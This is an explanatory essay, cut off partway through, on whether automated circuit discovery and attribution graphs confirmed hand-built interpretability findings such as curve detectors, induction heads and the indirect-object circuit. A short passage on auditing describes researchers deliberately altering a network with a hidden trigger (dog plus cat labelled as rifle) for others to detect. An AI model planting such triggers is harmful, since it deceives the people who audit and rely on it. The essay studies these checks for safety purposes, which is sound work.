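# Whether automated circuit discovery and attribution graphs vindicated hand-built circuit analysis

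## How circuits were found by hand

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a non-linear step (often setting negative values to zero) and passes on the result, which is its activation for that input. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of weights until the outputs are good. It leaves no record of what any particular weight is for, so researchers work backwards from the finished weights.

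Between 2020 and 2022, researchers found circuits by hand. They picked a small behaviour, formed a hypothesis about which parts of the model produced it, read the weights between those parts and ran experiments designed for that one case. They hoped the method would one day explain whole models. Automated search, learned dictionaries of features and, in 2025, attribution graphs have since taken over much of that work. Judging whether these newer tools confirmed the early results requires knowing what those results were and how good the evidence for them was at the time.

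### Features and circuits in an image classifier

Much of the vocabulary comes from a group at OpenAI that spent years on a single network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. In their account a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer, meaning a fixed weighted combination of that layer's neurons, and often a single neuron is enough. A circuit is a subgraph of the network: a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They then made three claims, which they labelled speculative:

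1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, they correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these rigorously too.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks (universality).

Olah and colleagues modeled their list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those claims survive in modern biology and the third turned out badly wrong, but Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even at that risk. Of their own claims, universality had the least evidence. They had seen curve detectors and a few other low-level features recur in several image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, and called this evidence anecdotal. They argued that if universality failed, researchers could still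 study circuits but would have to limit themselves to a handful of models that mattered to society.

Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Many researchers doubted that such neurons tracked anything a person could name, since a supposed dog detector might only detect fur. Olah and colleagues responded with seven arguments, several of them standard in visual neuroscience. They adjusted an image step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the resulting image showed curves. They also examined which photographs made the neuron fire, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated images to watch one neuron's activation fall as its neighbour's rose.

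In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues carried out these experiments in full, mostly on one neuron. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted over 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, and the labels separated cleanly by how strongly the neuron had fired. But the neuron fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the patches that activated it weakly contained no curve that Cammarata could see. When the team weighted each activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. Drawn curves could push the neuron 24 standard deviations above its average, though barely visible changes to a drawing could also change the activation a lot. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeated the test with the same synthetic curves on the same neurons,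 after finding and fixing small errors in a popular software copy of the network that had changed its behaviour significantly.

The remaining arguments came from the weights. A curve neuron gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. Each detector connects to it through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When an earlier detector has the same orientation as the curve neuron, the positive weights form an arc. A matching piece of curve at any point along that arc raises the curve neuron's activation, and a piece with the opposite orientation lowers it. A person can read this pattern of weights as an algorithm for detecting curves.

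If the reading is right, a person should also be able to set the weights by hand, without training the network. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a small Python program that did this for hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-set neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves and found that they responded approximately alike across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because a badly mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to yield working curve detectors. The account could still be incomplete, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. In a second check described in the talk, the team deleted a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network began to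 misclassify animals that faced right.

Analyzing circuits by hand was slow. The online journal Distill published the studies as a series, which included an inventory of every neuron in InceptionV1's first five layers. By the time of the talk, after thousands of hours of work, the team estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Olah still wrote that no human understood any non-trivial neural network.

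### The parts of a transformer

Language models have a different architecture, the transformer, so researchers had to rethink the method. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, gave the description of the transformer that later circuit work relies on.

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of around 50,000. It converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, a matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the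 vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Because every component contributes by addition, a researcher can split a logit into the contributions of individual components, apart from a final rescaling step.

Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. With $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$, the output of one head at position $i$ is

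$$h(x)_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\right).$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position $j$ when it computes its output at position $i$; researchers say that it "attends" from $i$ to $j$. Of the head's weight matrices, only $W_Q$ (for the "query" at position $i$) and $W_K$ (for the "key" at position $j$) affect this number, and together they form the head's QK circuit. The product $W_O W_V$ forms the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the two circuits are separable, and often saw errors caused by this separation in the weights of one-layer models. For example, a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because what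 it copies from "keep" does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It typically has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Researchers did much of the later hand analysis on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP of 3,072 neurons.

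Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. They had been much less successful at understanding MLP neurons, and they called leaving out MLPs a major weakness of their work.

### The induction head

The two-layer models turned out to contain a pair of heads that completes repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the pair raises the probability of B. In the prompt "Marie Curie wrote that Marie", assuming each word is one token, A is "Marie" and B is "Curie".

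1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the position just before it, and its OV circuit copies the earlier token's identity into the stream. The stream at position 2 now holds two things in separate subspaces: its own token, "Curie", and a record that "Marie" came just before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the last position from the token there, "Marie". It forms its keys from the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote. The key at position 2 therefore stands for "Marie", matches the query and draws the head's attention to "Curie".
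3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Curie" as the next word.

The mechanism depends on the one-position shift in the second step. A single layer cannot perform this shift, because a head's score for a pair of positions would depend only on the two tokens there, and the token "Curie" alone does not show which token came before it. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head enters the key of another.

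"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested its account of induction heads in two ways. First, the heads still showed the predicted attention pattern on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary statistics of language could not help. Second, the account implies that the matching and copying steps should each map tokens roughly onto themselves. A matrix that does this tends to have positive eigenvalues, and when the heads were plotted by how positive the eigenvalues of their QK and OV circuits were, the induction heads all fell in the corner where both were most positive. The paper notes that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. Even so, the mechanism in these toy models can be traced from input token to output logit through the weights alone, which no later study of a large model has matched by hand.

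In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked how much induction heads matter in bigger models. They defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and hypothesized that induction heads might account for most of it in transformers of any size.

They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and over the same window in-context learning rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction loss) to about 0.4, where it stayed. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never acquired much of it. Since two things may coincide without one causing the other, the team then changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key of the position before,

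$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number the model learns and $\sigma$ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. This hands even a one-layer model the shift that the previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. Finally the team removed heads from small trained models one at a time. In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning turned out to come from the induction heads.

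The evidence for large models was much weaker. The team ran no such removals at full scale, because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the model. Their evidence was the coincidence in time and some striking examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. In one, an induction head also helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in the other language. The team graded their evidence for the majority claim as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and only correlational for large models.

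The meaning of "induction head" had also shifted. Weights were too hard to read in large models, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads there by testing whether a head attended and copied in the right way on repeated random tokens. Passing this test shows that a head behaves like the one Elhage and colleagues analysed, but not that it works the same way. In 2024, the follow-up paper *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* still claimed only that induction heads may be critical for in-context learning.

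### Activation patching and the indirect-object circuit

Researchers could not work out deeper models' circuits directly from the weights, so they relied mainly on experiments. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single internal activation with the value it takes on another prompt, and measures the change in the output. If the two prompts differ only in the names they contain, a large change means the activation carried information about the names and the output depended on it. A knockout, or ablation, is a blunter test that removes a component's contribution. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that setting the contribution to zero gave noisy results, possibly because later layers rely on its usual value as a constant. They instead replaced it with its average over many prompts, which removes only the information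 that varies between prompts.

Ordinary patching changes an activation and everything downstream of it, so the experimenter cannot tell whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which sends the changed activation only along chosen connections and leaves the rest of the model's inputs unchanged.

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule produces it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They took the patched-in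 activations from prompts that used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output. Patching each head's direct path to the logits showed that disrupting three heads made the model worse at giving the right name. These name mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to the indirect object and copy it. Their OV circuits placed the input name among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, made the right name less likely. One speculative explanation is that they hedge against confident mistakes.

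The name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John" because of four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject), which were found by path patching into the name movers' queries. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and write information that steers the name movers away from the first. That information is mostly about the position of the first "John" and less about the name itself. One step further back in the circuit are duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads, which work with previous token heads to register the repetition in another way. Here the induction heads supply a pointer to a position, rather than predicting the next token as they did in the toy models, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how they do this.

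Wang and colleagues found the seventh class by accident. As a check, they knocked out all the name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, some of which had done quite different things before the knockout. The team added eight of these backup name mover heads, which brought the circuit to 26 heads in seven classes. They guessed that the backups were caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. The finding is a problem for every method that measures importance by removal, since a head can matter a great deal in normal operation and show almost no effect when removed.

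They judged the result by three criteria. In what follows, $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model, and $C$ is the circuit, with every head outside it replaced by that head's average output.

- **Faithfulness** requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage: for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small. This catches the case in which a model has two parallel mechanisms and the researcher has found only one.
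- **Minimality** requires that every head in the circuit matter, in the sense that its removal changes performance noticeably once some other suitable set of heads is gone.

The circuit passed minimality, although some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. It passed completeness for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads. But when an algorithm searched for the most damaging sets, the gap rose to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and those sets mixed heads from several classes in ways Wang and colleagues could not interpret. A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads scored 0.1 on faithfulness, closer to the full model than the 26-head version, yet even removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete. Wang and colleagues' own example thus showed that a good faithfulness score did not establish that a circuit was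 the right one.

The analysis also had gaps. It did not cover the MLP layers, and the model could no longer do the task when every MLP after the first was knocked out. In a quick look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, a similarly small set of heads acted on the output, but not all of them attended to the names. The circuit did suggest a way to fool the model. If detecting a duplicate is the key step, then repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary in the middle of the text raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. The authors conceded that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

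The task still became a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because success depends on a single token and an existing account was available for comparison. That paper reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small; the 99.3% above measures only how often the right name outscores the wrong one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads in some detail but misattributes the work to Anthropic.

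### The greater-than circuit

The indirect-object circuit consists only of attention heads. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) applied the same method to a task for which the model relies mainly on MLPs. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. Its score, the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, was 81.7%. For patching, Hanna, Liu and Variengien changed the start year to end in 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years above 32 then raises the probability of years above 01, and the score drops if that component matters.

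A few attention heads carried the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in the last four layers used it to make later years more likely. When only the circuit's paths received the original sentence and all other paths received the 01 version, the model kept 89.5% of its score. Swapping the two inputs lowered the score to −36.6%. Inside one of these MLPs, most neurons made almost no difference when patched. No single neuron computed greater-than, but the ten most important ones together roughly computed it.

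Hanna and colleagues also traced one of the model's mistakes to this circuit. On prompts of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model favours later years when it should favour earlier ones. The researchers did not establish how the MLPs carry out the comparison. The ordering of start years in the model's activations was a possible explanation, but erasing the dimensions that held this order made little difference to the result.

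### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The greater-than study could describe a useful circuit without settling what individual neurons represent, but an explanation of a whole model would have to settle it. Interpreting neurons had been a problem for the method from the start. Olah and colleagues had already described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation confirmed that these were separate triggers with no subtle property in common. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which no one can examine individually.

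To explain why one neuron can respond to unrelated things, Olah and colleagues pointed to another case in the same network. One layer has a neuron dedicated to cars, which it detects from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so difficulty in telling them apart can hardly be the cause. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons.

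The idea rests on a fact of geometry. A layer of $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. Suppose the layer stores features with strengths $a_j$ along directions $v_j$ of length one, so that its activations are $x=\sum_j a_j v_j$. Reading off feature $i$ by projection gives

$$v_i\cdot x \;=\; a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

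The second term is interference from the other features. It stays small as long as few features are active at once and their directions barely overlap. A photograph seldom shows a car and a dog in the same spot, so the two features can share neurons with little interference. If networks do this widely, the individual neuron is the wrong unit of analysis. The features still exist as directions, consistent with the first claim of *Zoom In*, but the list of neurons doesn't show which directions they are.

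In 2020 this was a hypothesis with a few worked examples from one image classifier. Olah listed as open questions how widespread polysemantic neurons were and whether there were "hidden features" that nobody saw because each was a small part of many neurons. Transformers gave more reason to worry. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding neurons outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by a hundred to one, so their outputs have to share space. They also wrote that the clearest path to understanding MLP layers would require individually interpretable neurons, and that they had had little success finding any. Olah and colleagues had hoped either to train networks without polysemantic neurons or to "unfold" an existing network into pure features. Superposition became the reason most researchers gave for abandoning raw neurons in favour of unfolding,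 though the strength of the evidence for superposition was later disputed.

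## What would count as vindication, continuation or replacement

By the end of 2022, hand-built circuit analysis had produced some well-tested mechanisms, a few claims about neural networks in general, a way of working and a long-range aim. These could fare quite differently, as Schwann's three claims about cells did. Asking whether later research vindicated "the early work" as a whole would lump together five things that can succeed or fail separately:

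1. particular findings, such as the induction head or the indirect-object circuit;
2. the general claim that networks consist of circuits a person can understand;
3. the unit of analysis, meaning the neurons, attention heads or directions in which researchers describe a circuit;
4. the procedure for finding a circuit and the standard of proof for accepting one;
5. the aim of a complete account of a model.

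A later result vindicates a claim if it supports the claim but could have contradicted it. Continuation and replacement depend on whether researchers still ask the old questions about the same kind of object. An algorithm that found the induction head without human help would both confirm the finding and make searching for it by hand unnecessary.

### The aim of a complete account

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues compared their pictures of the inside of a neural network to the view through the first microscopes. They argued that microscopes did more than add precision, because cell biology was a new kind of inquiry with new objects. They proposed a similar change in the study of neural networks, in which researchers would treat individual neurons and even individual weights as worth serious study and be willing to spend thousands of hours tracing them. They also used the comparison to answer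 the worry that such work was too qualitative to count as science. Microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* printed the first picture of a cell, which was also a qualitative result.

Researchers can rigorously test claims about a small circuit, but such claims cover very little of what a model does. Olah and colleagues suggested only that, with enough effort, people could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about circuits.

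A few months earlier, Evan Hubinger (2019) had reported a bolder version in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The post drew on long exchanges with Olah, but Hubinger warned that it was his own interpretation. Olah pictured interpretability as compilation in reverse. A compiler turns code that programmers can read into machine instructions, and the researcher would turn a trained network into readable code. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and understandable to people. Olah contrasted this with much other interpretability work, which tried to approximate what networks do in particular cases.

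In *Zoom In* the network is the specimen under the microscope, but in that post's "microscope AI" the network is the microscope. People would train a model only to predict, never let it act, and look inside it to learn what it had picked up about the world. Olah's example was Google Translate, which a microscope user would study for the linguistic knowledge stored inside it instead of using it to translate. He thought such systems were unlikely to compete with AI agents, and he ranked the idea last of four uses for interpretability.

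He listed auditing first, meaning checks on a finished model that catch problems reliably rather than by luck. His team practised with a game in which one researcher altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to find the alteration without looking at the network's errors. Auditing has the most to gain from a complete account of the model, because a fault could be in any part nobody has explained.

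In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) restated the aim for language models, where superposition had made structure much harder to find. He now described circuits as a foundation to which researchers could reduce a claim when they needed to check it. Programmers can similarly reduce a program to machine instructions, but they seldom work at that level. He expected most of the interesting work to deal with larger structures, such as families of related features.

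Olah wanted the foundation because searches that start from a plausible idea are easily misled. For example, a probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, can seem to find a "dog head detector" in a layer that so far has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together those features predict a dog's head. The safety goal remained as ambitious as before. To support a claim such as "a model will never lie", researchers would have to cover everything the model might do, and a complete set of features might give them something to enumerate. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative. A year later, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) described the whole field's aim as completely specifying a network's computation, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode.

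### How "circuit" changed its meaning

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights between them "in the original network". Two years later, Wang and colleagues used the word for 26 attention heads they had selected and tested by their effect on one task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes circuits as groups of components that closely replicate a model's performance on a narrow task. It cites both earlier papers for this, although the definition in *Zoom In* doesn't mention a task or performance.

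*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method behind Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs. It acknowledges that parts of the literature had relaxed the original definition of a circuit to include almost any subgraph of components, with edges computed by some attribution or intervention. Its own graphs differ from both the original and the relaxed kinds of circuit.

| Work | Nodes | Edges | Holds for |
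|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | Features, usually single neurons | Weights in the original network | Every input |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention heads | Effects measured by patching | Prompts of one task |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Active transcoder features, with tokens, errors and outputs | Linear effects in a replacement model | One prompt |

The meaning of "mechanistic" has changed as well. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. They identify four current uses, of which the narrowest requires a claim about causes inside the model and a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural, with the label applied either to all interpretability research or to the work of one research community.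 By 2024 that community had returned to using gradient-based attribution, the approach behind saliency maps.

Other researchers have tried to reserve the term for a complete causal pathway from input to output. Induction heads would not qualify, because they are only part of such a pathway. Since the label may describe who did the research, shared vocabulary is poor evidence that attribution graphs and *Zoom In* belong to the same scientific programme.

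### The case for continuity

The argument for continuity assumes that the 2020 programme was about features as directions, and that single neurons were only a convenient case. If so, a learned dictionary is the "unfolding" that Olah and colleagues had hoped for. *Zoom In* supports this premise, though nearly all its worked examples were neurons. But when OpenAI released Microscope, a collection of visualisations of nine vision models, it described the circuits project as reverse engineering networks by analysing individual neurons and their connections.

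A second premise is that the real departure from *Zoom In* was the search for important components. An attention head or a whole MLP layer does many unrelated jobs across different texts, so learning that it matters for a task doesn't show what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues point out that automated search methods isolate such components without interpreting them. Patching measures the size of an effect, and generally doesn't give linear weights that a person could read as they could a curve detector's. By this reasoning, the indirect-object circuit had already departed from *Zoom In*, even though people found it by hand.

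Transcoders are supposed to restore what was missing. People can often describe what their features mean, and one feature's effect on another is linear once the attention patterns are fixed, so the edges behave like weights again. Ameisen and colleagues judged transcoder-based work "closer in spirit to the original circuits vision", but conceded that it depends on quantities taken from a particular prompt. The handling of attention also draws on Elhage and colleagues, who studied what heads copy separately from where they attend. They also discussed an extension to MLP layers that Ameisen and colleagues say is essentially the approach they use.

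The last premise concerns the aim of circuit research. Ameisen and colleagues' "North Star" is a circuit of interpretable units joined by interpretable edges, valid for every input. They say they fall short of it because an attribution graph is only valid locally. The case for continuity is therefore good as a claim about what the research aims for, but it leaves open whether anyone can achieve that aim. The case also comes from inside the programme, since Olah is an author of both papers.

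### The case for replacement

Someone could accept most of that and still conclude that a different activity has replaced circuit analysis. The change in what "circuit" means matters because evidence for one kind of circuit doesn't automatically support claims about another. For example, finding a set of heads that reproduces a task doesn't show that anyone can read the weights between features. Nor can a legible attribution graph establish, just by being legible, that a published set of heads was the right one.

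An attribution graph also describes a different object, a replacement model in which trained transcoder features stand in for the original model's MLP layers. For a given prompt, researchers add the reconstruction errors back in so that the replacement's activations and outputs match the original's exactly. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this match doesn't guarantee the same mechanisms. They compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away.

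They also give an example where a clearer graph may be less accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But in the per-layer graph, some of the Copenhagen features had activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features had then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph leaves out real steps.

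Early circuits involved simplification too. Many of the connections in Olah and colleagues' examples run through a narrow intermediate step, and the weights they displayed were the product of the weights on either side of it, ignoring a non-linear operation in between. But that product came from the network's own weights. A transcoder's weights come from a separate training run and may produce the same outputs in a different way, so transcoder circuits need stronger evidence that they describe the original network.

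Attribution graphs also give less general explanations than hand-built circuits do. The weights into a curve detector are the same for every photograph, whereas an edge in an attribution graph depends on how active a feature is on one prompt and takes that prompt's attention patterns as given. In Hubinger's account, Olah had wanted to go beyond research that approximates networks in particular cases, and by his distinction attribution graphs are research of that kind. Replacement models do have some weights that hold across prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues used them to map how features combine when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. Outside such narrow domains, they found most of these weights hard to understand, partly because two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them.

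People still carry out much of the procedure. Ameisen and colleagues labelled features by hand because they generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones. They also grouped related features by hand, after the automated groupings they tried proved insufficient, and they treated a finished graph as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention. The argument for replacement is therefore strongest on the object of study and the scope of an explanation. It is much weaker on the aim and the idea of a feature, where the texts support continuity.

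### What evidence would bear on each part

A finding gains support when a method with no access to the published answer identifies the same parts of the same model and assigns them the same roles. It gains much less support if developers adjust a search until it returns the published circuit. A rival account that better predicted the effects of interventions would count against the finding. A tool's failure to find a mechanism is harder to interpret, because the tool may not cover that kind of mechanism. For example, attribution graphs don't explain how attention patterns form, so a graph without a QK circuit is no evidence that the model lacks one.

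Few people in the field would deny that some circuits are understandable, so testing the general claim requires measuring how much of a model they cover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* states the claim as a hypothesis that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The hypothesis would gain support if understandable parts accounted for a growing share of the computation as tools improved, on ordinary text as well as on chosen prompts. It would count against the hypothesis if the unexplained share stopped shrinking however large the feature dictionary grew.

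The record in 2023 was poor by this measure. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and two others, the opening sceptical position was that current work failed to explain much of models' performance, even after encouraging results from learned dictionaries. Researchers also need a control, because a method can find structure that training did not put there. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, in badly designed experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations. If circuits from an untrained network were just as easy to read, a readable circuit would be weak evidence that the method had found something the model learned.

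Neurons and directions need separate tests as units of analysis. The case for neurons would be stronger if circuits built from them were as small and readable as circuits built from dictionary features, and reproduced the model equally well. The main test for directions is stability, meaning that dictionaries of different sizes should contain the same features. Ameisen and colleagues found some evidence against this stability. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also seemed to become more specialised as the transcoder grew. It is hard to call a unit "fundamental", as *Zoom In* did, if it changes with the size of the dictionary.

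A faster algorithm that found the same circuits could make hand analysis obsolete without changing the standard of proof. But hand analysis would still be useful wherever a researcher's hypothesis led to a mechanism that the algorithm had missed. Olah and colleagues saw two common proposals for judging interpretability research, benchmarks and user studies, and argued for a third, the falsifiable claims of natural science. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. This standard would look too weak if circuits that had passed several independent checks, as the curve detectors did, later failed as often as circuits accepted on a single score.

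The most convincing evidence for the aim would be a complete account of even one small language model that held for every input, predicted behaviour on unusual prompts and left an unexplained remainder small enough to bound. Many good explanations of single prompts wouldn't be enough unless they combined into one such account. The aim would look hopeless if the effort needed to explain models grew much faster than the models themselves, or if models came to use concepts that people don't share. Hubinger reported that Olah had found InceptionV1 more interpretable than the older AlexNet, and expected concepts to keep getting clearer until models reached about human level, after which they would become crisp but alien. A laboratory's decision to drop the aim would be weaker evidence against it, since the decision may only reflect cost or urgency.

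Whether people can understand the account also matters. In 2023 Olah hoped that human analysis would be enough. He compared interpretability automated by AI to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which people cannot follow. He also worried about trusting one AI system to audit another, though he would accept automation if it turned out to be the best approach. An account that only machines could follow might be faithful to the network, but it would not be the readable code that Hubinger described in 2019.

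## Rediscovery tests: can an algorithm find the circuits people found?

One way to check a hand-built circuit is to let an algorithm search the same model and compare the results. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) did this for several published circuits. They described circuit research as a workflow in which a researcher chooses a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric, decides which parts of the network to treat as units, and then runs patching experiments until only the necessary connections remain. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), automates only the patching experiments, so people still do the rest, including explaining what the surviving parts do.

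### How ACDC searches

ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output. Since every node adds its output to the residual stream, an edge runs from each node to every later one. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. To remove an edge, the algorithm replaces its value with the value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names.

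Let $G$ be the full model and $H$ the part of the graph that is still intact. The algorithm compares their predictions using the KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\|H)$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The researcher sets a threshold $\tau$.

1. Start with $H=G$ and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time, beginning with those from the latest layers.
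3. Patch the edge to get $H_{\text{new}}$. If $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\|H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\|H)<\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. When no nodes are left, return $H$ as the circuit.

As an invented example, take a model with two attention heads, A and B, followed by one MLP, M, and ignore the edges from the input. With $\tau=0.05$, a run might go like this:

| Edge tested | Divergence with the edge patched | Increase | Decision |
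|---|---|---|---|
| M → output | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| B → output | 0.02 | 0.02 | Remove |
| A → output | 0.05 | 0.03 | Remove |
| B → M | 0.06 | 0.01 | Remove |
| A → M | 0.86 | 0.80 | Keep |

The circuit is A → M → output, and its divergence from the full model is 0.06. This exceeds the threshold because small losses add up over many removals. With $\tau=0.025$, the algorithm would also have kept A → output, so the size of the circuit depends on the threshold the researcher picks.

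The order of the search can matter too. Suppose M needs a signal from either A or B, and both supply it. Patching B → M changes nothing, so the algorithm removes that edge. A is then the only source left, which makes A → M look essential. The resulting circuit is missing half of the mechanism, and if the algorithm had tested A → M first, it would have dropped A instead of B. Conmy and colleagues confirmed the problem on a toy transformer with an OR gate of this kind. Real models also contain redundancy, such as the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

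### What ACDC recovered and what it missed

The researchers tested ACDC on five circuits. Three came from language models: the indirect-object circuit, the greater-than circuit, and a circuit Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had worked out in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The other two came from tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs.

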